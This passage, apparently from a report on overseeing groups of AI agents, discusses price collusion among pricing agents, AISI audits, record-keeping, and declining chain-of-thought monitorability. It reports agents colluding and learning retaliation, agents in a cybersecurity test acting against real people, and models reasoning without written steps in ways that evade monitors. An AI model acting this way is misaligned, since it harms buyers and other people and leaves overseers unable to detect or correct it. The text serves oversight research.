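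Srinivasan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a single agent as the benchmark, since it does the whole job and has no other agent to rely on. That is reasonable for a team, because people want a team to act like one careful worker, although a single agent can also make a bad choice. The same benchmark would be useless for competing sellers, because a single agent that set both sellers' prices to maximise their joint profit would charge the monopoly price of 1.92, and colluding sellers' prices would look low by comparison.

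### Arranging access in advance

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Pricing research shows how much later oversight can depend on records kept earlier. A learning agent overwrites its old estimates, so an investigator can't recover last year's policy unless someone saved a copy. The original audit for calibrated regret requires probabilities that the seller has to log at the time, and the German petrol study relied on a database that began about four years before the software spread.

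Evidence from other settings is mostly anecdotal. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), added real-time monitoring before resuming them. AISI specialises in oversight, but it made this change only after the incident, and we can't tell whether earlier monitoring would have prevented what happened.

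Early access also has drawbacks. Germany's price database may have helped pricing software as well as researchers, and an agent's full records can contain trade secrets or personal data. When agents belong to different operators, each operator can save only its own agent's records. Only a public authority with legal powers, or a platform that all the operators had agreed to use, could test the agents together.

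### Where other groups are harder or easier to monitor

Pricing is unusually easy to study. Each action is a single number, so researchers can list an agent's possible responses and calculate what a different price would have earned. The same sellers meet thousands of times, so agents have time to learn retaliation and researchers get plenty of data. Buyers are also the clear losers from collusion, since they pay the higher price.

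A team of coding agents may work together only once, so findings about learned retaliation may not apply to it. Its members are also supposed to coordinate. The groups in Riedl's game had to coordinate to reach the target, and a monitor that detected their coordination would not have detected any harm. The supervisor of a coding team has to decide which kinds of coordination are unwanted, a question that competition law has largely settled for prices.

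In other ways a team is easier to monitor than a market. One operator usually runs all the agents and can read every transcript, stop the work and restart it with a change. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments had separate conversations and could communicate only through the system's messages and tasks or shared files, so the operator had a complete record of what they told each other. Competing sellers have no comparable record, and their agents may exchange nothing except prices.

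The agents' private reasoning may become less useful as evidence. It was already an imperfect guide in Lee and Park's pricing markets, where an accurate reasoning trace could accompany a high price. AISI has since tracked how easily monitors can oversee new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

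One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

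The trend is likely to continue. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Working out the most profitable reply to a rival's price in the standard market is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A model with this ability could plausibly plan a pricing strategy, including retaliation, without writing it down, although AISI tested mathematics, not pricing. Messages between agents should remain useful to monitors for longer, because agents with separate conversations still need some channel to share information that only one of them has. But a supervisor who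 relied on messages would miss the coordination in the guessing game and in most of the pricing simulations, because those agents sent none.
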